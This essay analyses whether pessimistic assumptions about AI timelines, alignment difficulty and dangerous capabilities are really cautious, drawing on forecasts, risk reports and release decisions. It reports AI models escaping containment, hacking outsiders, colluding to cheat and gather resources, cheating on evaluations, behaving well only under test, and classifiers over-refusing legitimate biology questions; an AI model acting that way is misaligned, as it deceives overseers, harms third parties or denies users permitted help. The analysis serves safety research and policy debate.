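Ord and Forethought both wrote before the forecasts moved sharply. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. He has a reputation for short timelines, yet in March Ord read his forecast as giving only a 27 percent chance that AI would match top human experts at almost every mental task by 2028. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for a more limited milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

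Three months later, the group revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its members all forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, that had less than a 4 percent chance.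 Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) said he had at first largely endorsed the METR findings but then decided that people were reacting too strongly. He pointed out that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show that an automated researcher would quickly learn everything else. He also thought that extra computing power for experiments might explain about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance did. Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculated that even a sevenfold speedup would imply that the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers how many colleagues they would give up to keep its best models instead of using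 an older one, the median answer was 40 percent, which he took to imply a speedup of about 1.3 times. That figure probably understates the effect of having AI at all, since the researchers would still have had the older model.

The recent record favours forecasts of faster progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected faster progress than occurred, and only slightly. Someone who moves her expected dates earlier because of this record is improving her best estimate, but she hasn't yet added a safety margin. If she treats the correction as a margin, she may wrongly think she has hedged.

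Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* and put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Even this more cautious figure makes early arrival much more important to research planning than it was in January. The researcher who thought 2035 was twice as likely as 2027 needed to cut the risk 2.6 times as much in the early scenario to justify focusing on it. If she now thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, she needs to cut it only 0.65 times as much.

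The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a researcher should account for the chance of a slowdown before she rearranges her work. If she accepts a 60 percent chance of some milestone in 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that year, she should plan with a probability of 0.7 × 60, or 42 percent.

Researchers' leverage also changes as the date approaches. Greenblatt was writing about the next few years, in which researchers could finish a lot of work. Few projects begun in December 2026 will affect a system built by the following summer, and Mowshowitz said he had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues responded to their forecast mainly by calling for a pause in frontier development. If they are right about the date,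 a researcher might do more good by helping to delay development than by starting a new experiment.

### If early arrival is a false alarm

Acting as if AI will come soon can be expensive for an individual. Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety researcher, has stopped saving for retirement because he is so sure that AI will kill everyone, according to *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026). If a 35-year-old who would have saved $10,000 a year stops for ten years, and her savings would have earned 5 percent above inflation, she will have about $330,000 less at 65. If she saves and the catastrophe comes, she loses only what she could have bought with the money in the meantime. The conservative assumption for her retirement planning is therefore that she will grow old, even if her work is to prepare for AI to arrive next year.

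Careers are harder to hedge, because a person can usually follow only one at a time. The right choice can differ even between people who expect powerful AI at the same time. A student who leaves a doctorate for a one-year safety project may lose the qualification that would have made her influential in 2035. Someone already working at a leading AI company gives up much less by concentrating on the next model, and has a better chance of affecting it.

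A field can divide its people among several possible arrival dates. Suppose each doubling of the number preparing for a date adds the same amount of protection, so that the first few people matter most. The field should then assign people to each date in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage. If early arrival has three times the leverage of later arrival, a field of 100 should assign 43 people to it at a probability of 20 percent, 75 at 50 percent, and 92 at 80 percent. With equal leverage, the numbers would be 20, 50, and 80. Ord's advice to lean somewhat towards early arrival fits a case where early arrival has only slightly more leverage.

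If all 100 prepare for early arrival and it doesn't come, they keep their skills and whatever work transfers, but they can't recover the time for projects that need years, such as training senior researchers or founding a new discipline. If they keep expecting AI within three years, they will never start a project that takes five. They may also lose credibility if they have publicly named a year. Wrongly expecting late arrival is worse, because a field that prepared only for 2040 would have little to offer if AI came in 2028, and might get no second chance.

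Mowshowitz says any plan should work if the crucial events happen in 2027 and still have a fallback if they don't. If a field of 100 people gives early arrival an 80 percent chance and assigns 92 of them to prepare for it, the other eight are the fallback. Those eight should start with the work that takes longest, because the 92 will be free to help with the rest if the crucial events don't happen in 2027.

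## Is it cautious to assume that alignment is hard?

Nobody knows how hard it will be to align powerful AI. People who assume the worst may be refusing to trust a model until its developer has shown that it is safe, or they may be choosing research that would matter most if alignment turned out to be very hard. Withholding trust is usually conservative. Choosing research this way is a bet on where effort will do the most good, and the same reasoning sometimes favours working on easier cases.

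### Who has to prove what

Suppose a developer says its new model won't try to undermine the people who run it, and a critic says it might. Neither can prove their claim, so one of them has to bear the burden of producing evidence. It makes sense to put that burden on the developer, because a missed danger would probably do far more harm than a false alarm, and because the developer has the model, the test results and a financial interest in the answer.

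Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that safety claims are harder to support. Most AI research shows that a system can do something, and a good score is enough for that. A safety claim is about what a system will not do, including in situations nobody has tested. A 99.9 percent success rate is excellent for most purposes, but a safety assessor needs to know about the other 0.1 percent. Navaie proposes requiring stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe and irreversible. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't suggest a similar figure for alignment, which has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate one.

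An AI model may also recognise a test and behave well while it is being tested. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that aligned models always pass her test. If nine out of ten misaligned models would fail it, a pass lowers her estimate to about 1 percent. If most misaligned models recognise the test, so that only two in ten fail, a pass lowers it only to about 8 percent, even though the developer would publish the same clean result.

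Her best estimate is still that the model is probably aligned, but she can demand stronger evidence without exaggerating the danger.

A strict standard can become impossible to meet. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can rule out every failure of a general-purpose system. If developers had to rule out every failure, they could never release anything, and careful testing would earn them no more trust than careless testing. He asks for evidence that outsiders can inspect and challenge, but such evidence seems to be rare. In a pilot study, he checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 percent.

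### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which raised the company's misalignment rating to "low", Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them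 to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

An argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm has to be made again for every stronger model, and eventually it will fail. There are signs that this failure is getting closer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated,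 meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much they have improved.

METR had raised similar doubts earlier in the year. In March, it warned that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 might be less sensitive than it looked, because the model might know when it was being tested. In May, METR agreed that the risk of that model automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. Anthropic had, for example, counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

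The headings of Anthropic's August report suggest another possible weakness, which is that its lines of evidence may not be independent. The company supports its claim that hidden, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" with four of them: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training it actually used, and its alignment assessment. It says that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the odds of misalignment start at even and each line of evidence, taken alone, would divide them by three. If the four are independent, the probability falls to about 1.2 percent. If a well-hidden problem that escaped one of them would escape them all, the other three add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 25 percent.

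### Why researchers study the worst case

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave several reasons for worst-case thinking. He thought researchers often confused these reasons with one another, and said he had done so himself until the day before he wrote the post.

His first reason applies when something is working against you. Suppose a misaligned AI could do serious harm in 1,000 ways, and human reviewers would catch 990 of them. An AI that chose at random would get past them once in 100 attempts. An AI that could work out what the reviewers miss would choose one of the other ten. Closing nine of those ten gaps would barely help, because the AI could still use the last one.

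Unlike a clever opponent, the process that trains the AI has no aim of producing a misaligned model, though it may produce one. The risk therefore depends on how common misaligned models are among those it could produce. Shlegeris noted that if half of those models were aligned, we would have a 50 percent chance of surviving. Halving the share of misaligned models would halve the risk of getting one, whereas closing half the gaps against such an opponent might achieve nothing. Someone who assumes the worst about both the trained model and the training process will underrate work that makes misaligned models rarer.

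Researchers may also assume the worst because it gives them a more general solution. A cryptographer designs a code as if someone were reading every message, even though usually nobody is, because a code that stays secure under constant spying will also work without it. A project can also have many unlikely ways to fail. If each of 100 independent failures has a 0.5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 39 percent, so it is worth having a few people work through even the far-fetched ones.

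Paul Christiano turned this attitude into a procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a way of training an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the method produces a system that deliberately works against people. He adds details to the story, and if they contradict each other, he backtracks and tries a different version. If the story holds together, he abandons the method, or adds an assumption that rules the story out, and starts again.

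This lets Christiano make progress with very simple imagined cases, since a method meant to work everywhere has to work in those too. He also doesn't need to predict what future AI will look like or how fast it will improve. He guessed that there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of this kind. If the search failed, he expected it to reveal simple situations in which severe misalignment seemed inevitable, which would be worth knowing.

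### What the worst case leaves out

The drawback is that one plausible failure story is enough to reject a method that would usually work. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is easy and existing methods are enough, a 50 percent chance that it is of middling difficulty, and a 30 percent chance that it is hard. A team could improve a monitoring method that works only in the middling case, with a 90 percent chance of finishing in time. The chance that this work prevents a failure is 0.9 × 50 percent, or 45 percent. If the team instead searches for a method that works in both the middling and hard cases, the chance is between 20 and 40 percent, using Christiano's odds and assuming that a method with no known failure story really works.

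Swapping the middling and hard probabilities lowers the monitoring method's chance to 27 percent and leaves the range for the ambitious search unchanged. Even a team that thinks alignment is probably hard could therefore reasonably choose either. But companies have commercial reasons to pay for monitoring anyway, so an extra researcher may be more useful on the ambitious search.

This example assumes that each method either works or fails, but research more often improves the odds slightly. The gain is then largest when the outcome is most uncertain, as with the research programme that doubled the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. If each unit of effort adds the same small amount to the log-odds, the gain in probability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). The table shows the gain from work that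 raises the odds of success by a tenth.

| Chance of success before the work | *p*(1 − *p*) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.38 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.09 |

The same work is about five times as valuable when the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent as when it is 5 or 95 percent. Shlegeris therefore concluded that people who think catastrophe is unlikely should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, while people who think it is nearly certain should work on scenarios that are better than they expect.

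The likelihood of each scenario matters too. Suppose success has a 50 percent chance if alignment is of middling difficulty and a 5 percent chance if it is hard. If effort moves the log-odds of success equally in both cases, a researcher should work on the hard case only if she thinks it is more than about five times as likely as the middling one. Nobody has shown that effort does move them equally. A neglected hard problem might be solved quickly once someone has the first good idea, or it might never be solved.

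### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the possibilities in a similar way and gave a plan for each. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it to follow written principles. The main dangers are then misuse and social disruption, so the company would speed up beneficial uses and perhaps help policymakers address those dangers.

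In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic's job would be to identify the risks and to find and spread safe training methods. In the pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves and so should not build one. Anthropic would then gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and try to persuade the world to stop trying to build such systems.

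Anthropic observed that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It therefore said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim safety, but still lets the company divide its research among optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios.

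Anthropic's risk ratings have risen slightly since then. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from the models the company had deployed by that summer as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 rating was "low". These ratings describe current models, so they can't show which scenario is true of much stronger ones.

Anthropic's commitments have moved the other way. In February 2026 the company replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for itself on dangerous capabilities. According to Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints are listed in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the new version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for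 flexibility and said that the company has far more influence on the rest of the industry if it stays at the frontier.

His defence has some force, because a pause by one company prevents little harm if its rivals carry on. But the change weakens the 2023 rule, because a developer that will continue without sufficient evidence of safety no longer requires that evidence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is a great company if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder. So in practice the company is betting that the problems are of intermediate difficulty.

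### Two readings of the past year

In 2026 optimists and pessimists began to have real incidents to argue about. In tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

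An optimist can point out that the testers had removed the normal protections, noticed the behaviour and published it, and that engineers can fix problems they can see. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. Anthropic gave Congress a reassuring account of other incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, calling them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Mowshowitz's post notes that the company later walked this back.

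Optimists also expect AI to do much of the remaining research. People can check some alignment work by experiment or formal proof, so they could give that part to AI systems first. The results could then make it safer to hand over the more conceptual questions. This could fail if the conceptual questions are the urgent ones, or if a misaligned system does the checkable work well and the rest badly without anyone noticing.

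Pessimists see a pattern in AI incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reaching the internet and hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The public learned of this only at the end of July, and learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. If companies struggle to contain and report on systems like these, there is little reason to expect them to succeed with much stronger ones.

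The incidents are better evidence against the optimistic scenario than for the pessimistic one, because they show that existing techniques did not reliably prevent dangerous behaviour, but not that better techniques would fail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the incidents to improve safety. She also warns that good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. It would be more informative to know whether a fix for one kind of misbehaviour also prevents kinds the developer never trained against.

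### How pessimism can justify gambling

Assuming that alignment is hard can make reckless actions look reasonable, even though the assumption usually sounds cautious. The more likely someone thinks failure is, the less there seems to be to lose by taking a risk. For example, an action that halves humanity's chance of survival lowers it by 47.5 percentage points if it starts at 95 percent, but by only 2.5 points if it starts at 5 percent.

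Suppose a company fears that a rival will soon build dangerous AI. It can try to slow everyone down, or it can race to build its own first, using methods it doesn't trust. The chances of survival below are invented.

| | Alignment is very hard | Alignment is of middling difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 5% | 60% |
| Race | 10% | 40% |

Suppose that racing would raise the chance of survival from 5 to 10 percent if alignment is very hard, but lower it from 60 to 40 percent if alignment is moderately hard. Racing is then better only if the company is more than 80 percent sure that alignment is very hard. If the company thinks the two cases are equally likely but assumes the harder one to be safe, it will race and cut its overall estimate of the chance of survival from 32.5 to 25 percent. The conservative assumption for this decision is the easier case, because racing does more harm there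 than it does good in the harder case.

Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than this imaginary company, rejected such gambles in the 2022 essay *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He imagined someone with a clever scheme for saving the world who wants to act as if it will work, because everyone will die anyway if it doesn't. He called this an escape from an uncomfortable reality. He argued that people who allow themselves one convenient assumption tend to add others, and that each addition makes their plan less likely to fit the real situation. A plan that needs three independent assumptions, each 20 percent likely, has a 0.8 percent chance of fitting it. He advised people to keep thinking about the world as it is, so that they could take advantage of a lucky surprise if one came.

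His warning is compatible with Shlegeris's advice that pessimists should work on scenarios that are better than they expect, because the consequences of a mistaken hopeful assumption depend on the decision it is used for. A researcher who develops a monitoring method for the middling case loses mainly her time if alignment turns out to be hard. A company that builds a more powerful system because it assumes the same method will work may do permanent harm, so it has to account for the cases in which the method fails.

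## Is overestimating a model's dangerous abilities the safe error when deciding on release?

A developer loses little if it overestimates what a model can do and adds an easy safeguard it didn't need. The same error does more harm if the developer withholds the model altogether, and it becomes dangerous if people are relying on the model to protect them.

### What tests can rule out

Developers usually make release decisions by checking a model against capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one of the company's thresholds, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make, get or use such a weapon.

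Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices build weapons, because the test itself would mean helping them. Testers use substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. A model's score on these is usually a lower bound on what it could do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that better prompts, extra training, longer runs or different supporting software might bring out abilities that the testers never saw. Results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 93 percent chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts, and an attacker who can tell when an answer works needs only one success. OpenAI therefore counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts.

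A model might also underperform on purpose. METR checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for this, partly by having another AI review the model's reasoning, and judged it unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Ordinary faults can also lower a model's scores. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the model stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and it scored below an older model on some tests.

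Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. A model with internet access may look up an answer that it couldn't have worked out, and METR caught GPT-5 cheating many times. Developers can often find these errors by reading the model's working, but the working won't show an ability that nobody has brought out.

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if its true ability is 50 or more on some scale, and testers think their methods underestimate it by 5 to 20 points. A measured score of 25 means a true ability of 30 to 45, so the model is not dangerous. A score of 47 means a true ability of at least 52, so the model is dangerous. A score of 40 means a true ability of 45 to 60, so the testers can't tell whether the model is dangerous. A developer who requires proof of danger will add safeguards once the measured score reaches 45. One who requires danger to be ruled out will add them at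 30. If models gain 15 points a year, the second developer will add safeguards a year earlier.

Ruling danger out is also becoming more expensive. To interpret a model's score, testers often need to know how skilled people do on the same tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In more and more cases, nobody will probably be able to tell whether a model is dangerous, so the developer's rule for uncertain cases matters more than its rule for clear ones.

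### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced an unclear case in May 2025 as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of required protections. All of its earlier models had run under ASL-2. The policy required ASL-3 for any model that had reached the weapons threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

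Anthropic knew that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the substitute tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold, and said that finding out takes longer as models get closer to it. It still applied ASL-3 when it released Opus 4, and described this as a precaution.

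Anthropic did not assume the worst in every case. It concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, was not close to the ASL-3 threshold, and that Claude Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate models that read questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past all its defences. To protect the model's weights from theft, it used more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If a thief can copy only a megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice.

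The classifiers needed what Anthropic called "moderate" extra computing, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company expected these mistakes to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It also said it might go back to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. In the meantime, it would get practice with protections it expected to need soon anyway. A false alarm would therefore have done little harm, and only temporarily, which is a good reason to act on weak evidence of danger.

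### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. The company treated it as having High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help people with basic training to create a biological threat, while admitting that it had no definitive evidence. In June, OpenAI had said it expected its coming models to reach that level. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) rejected waiting to see whether an attack happened before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

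The test results were mixed. In OpenAI's test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the model scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the 42 percent median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, it beat a strong individual expert but not a group of experts working to a consensus. It correctly answered four of SecureBio's ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while the older model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts thought it could save a trained researcher days of work, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

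OpenAI was also cautious because its previous models had already been close to the danger threshold. Each new model might look only slightly better than the last, but several small improvements could together cross the threshold. If five releases in a row each improve by 4 percent, the last is about 22 percent better than the model before the first. A rule that applies only when a model is much better than its predecessor would never be triggered.

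Boaz Barak of OpenAI said the company couldn't be sure that ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*).

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons, and never to give detailed practical instructions on dual-use biology, meaning work that could lead to either a treatment or a weapon. A fast classifier detects whether each conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer is safe to show. The company can also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

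### Refusing the wrong people

OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately difficult set of examples. It caught 84 percent of the dangerous ones, and 65 percent of the examples it flagged were dangerous, so it blocked about 45 harmless examples for every 100 dangerous ones in the set. OpenAI said it had accepted more wrongly blocked answers to catch more dangerous ones.

Ordinary questions are easier to judge, but almost all of them are harmless, so even a low error rate affects many people. Suppose users ask a million questions about biology, of which 100 are dangerous. If the monitor catches 84 of those and wrongly blocks one in 200 of the rest, it blocks about 5,000 legitimate questions, or about 60 for each dangerous one it stops. If each mistake wastes half an hour, other people lose about 30 hours for each dangerous question stopped. That seems reasonable when the danger is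 an epidemic, but it would be a lot for a safeguard against rude jokes.

A more accurate monitor would reduce these mistakes, but not the refusals that OpenAI intends. Its category of high-risk dual-use biology includes work on vaccines and drugs, and the model withholds practical detail from members of the general public even when they are plainly scientists. This hinders researchers and eventually makes patients wait longer for treatments.

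Both companies try to reduce it by making exceptions. OpenAI said it was building a programme to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers on dual-use topics, while still blocking help with weapons. Anthropic exempts some users from particular classifiers if it already has a relationship with their organisation and they have a record of following its rules. This probably works well for a large pharmaceutical company, but a new laboratory in a poor country may need the help just as much and have no such record.

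### Who controls the margin?

Anthropic added a safety margin when it treated Opus 4 as more dangerous than it could prove. Critics pointed out that the company could also remove such margins. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, noted that the policy in force at the time did not publicly define ASL-4, and that the company's summary of past changes did not mention dropping the promise.

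Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also said it could not change the policy without the board's approval. After the article appeared, it added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, and Obsolete acknowledged that a marked-up document linked from the company's website discussed the change. But the original promise had also covered the tests that would give early warning of ASL-4, and the new policy did not spell those out. The release depended on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 protections, and without those details outsiders had a harder time checking it.

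The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explicitly requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, abilities that improve after the tests, and safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

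A company also can't measure its safety margin without first saying where the limit is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 AI companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

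Anthropic's experience led it to rewrite its policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long trial it supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

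The company added the safeguards despite the ambiguity, and it said that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. That largely failed, partly because a company that says it cannot rule out a danger gives others only a weak reason to believe the danger is real.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached the higher thresholds. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that reaching them would have required very expensive protections or even a pause. The rule was meant to make the company err towards caution, but the more burdensome the requirements, the more tempting it became to read an unclear result as below the threshold.

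The new policy removes much of that pressure by requiring less of the company. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It presents many stronger measures, including security that could keep out the most capable governments, as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes regular reports on the overall risk.

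Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, especially the loss of the commitment to pause, but came to think that an honest policy was better than one the company would not follow. They also noted that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work. Another way to address the incentive would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That would keep the burdensome consequences but take the decision away from the people who bear them.

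Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, according to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview

The precaution for Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent was a filter. In April 2026 Anthropic took a much more expensive precaution when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

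Some people suspected that Mythos' cyber capabilities had been exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many tests and its release had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos and others used tests too easy to separate the two models.

Epoch AI distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it (working out how to use it to break in). It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model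 would succeed against well-defended systems.

The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 3.6 times the 2025 level. But Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE said that some small open models, which anyone can download and run, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms than its predecessors and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which saves people time.

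So Anthropic was probably right that the model would have helped attackers. Whether withholding it did much good depends on how defenders used the time. If the trend holds, other leading models should match Mythos about seven months later, in November. Anthropic opened a model of the same class as Mythos to the public sooner. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that anyone could use Claude Fable 5 from 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

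Defenders were slow to fix the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, the firm counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software. The list may lag behind the actual repairs, but a head start protects users only after someone has written a fix and they have installed it.

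Meanwhile, attackers were managing without the best models. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

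This weakens the case for withholding a model, since only harm that attackers couldn't do without the model is a reason to withhold it. Some case remains, because that harm may include attacks that good ordinary security can't stop.

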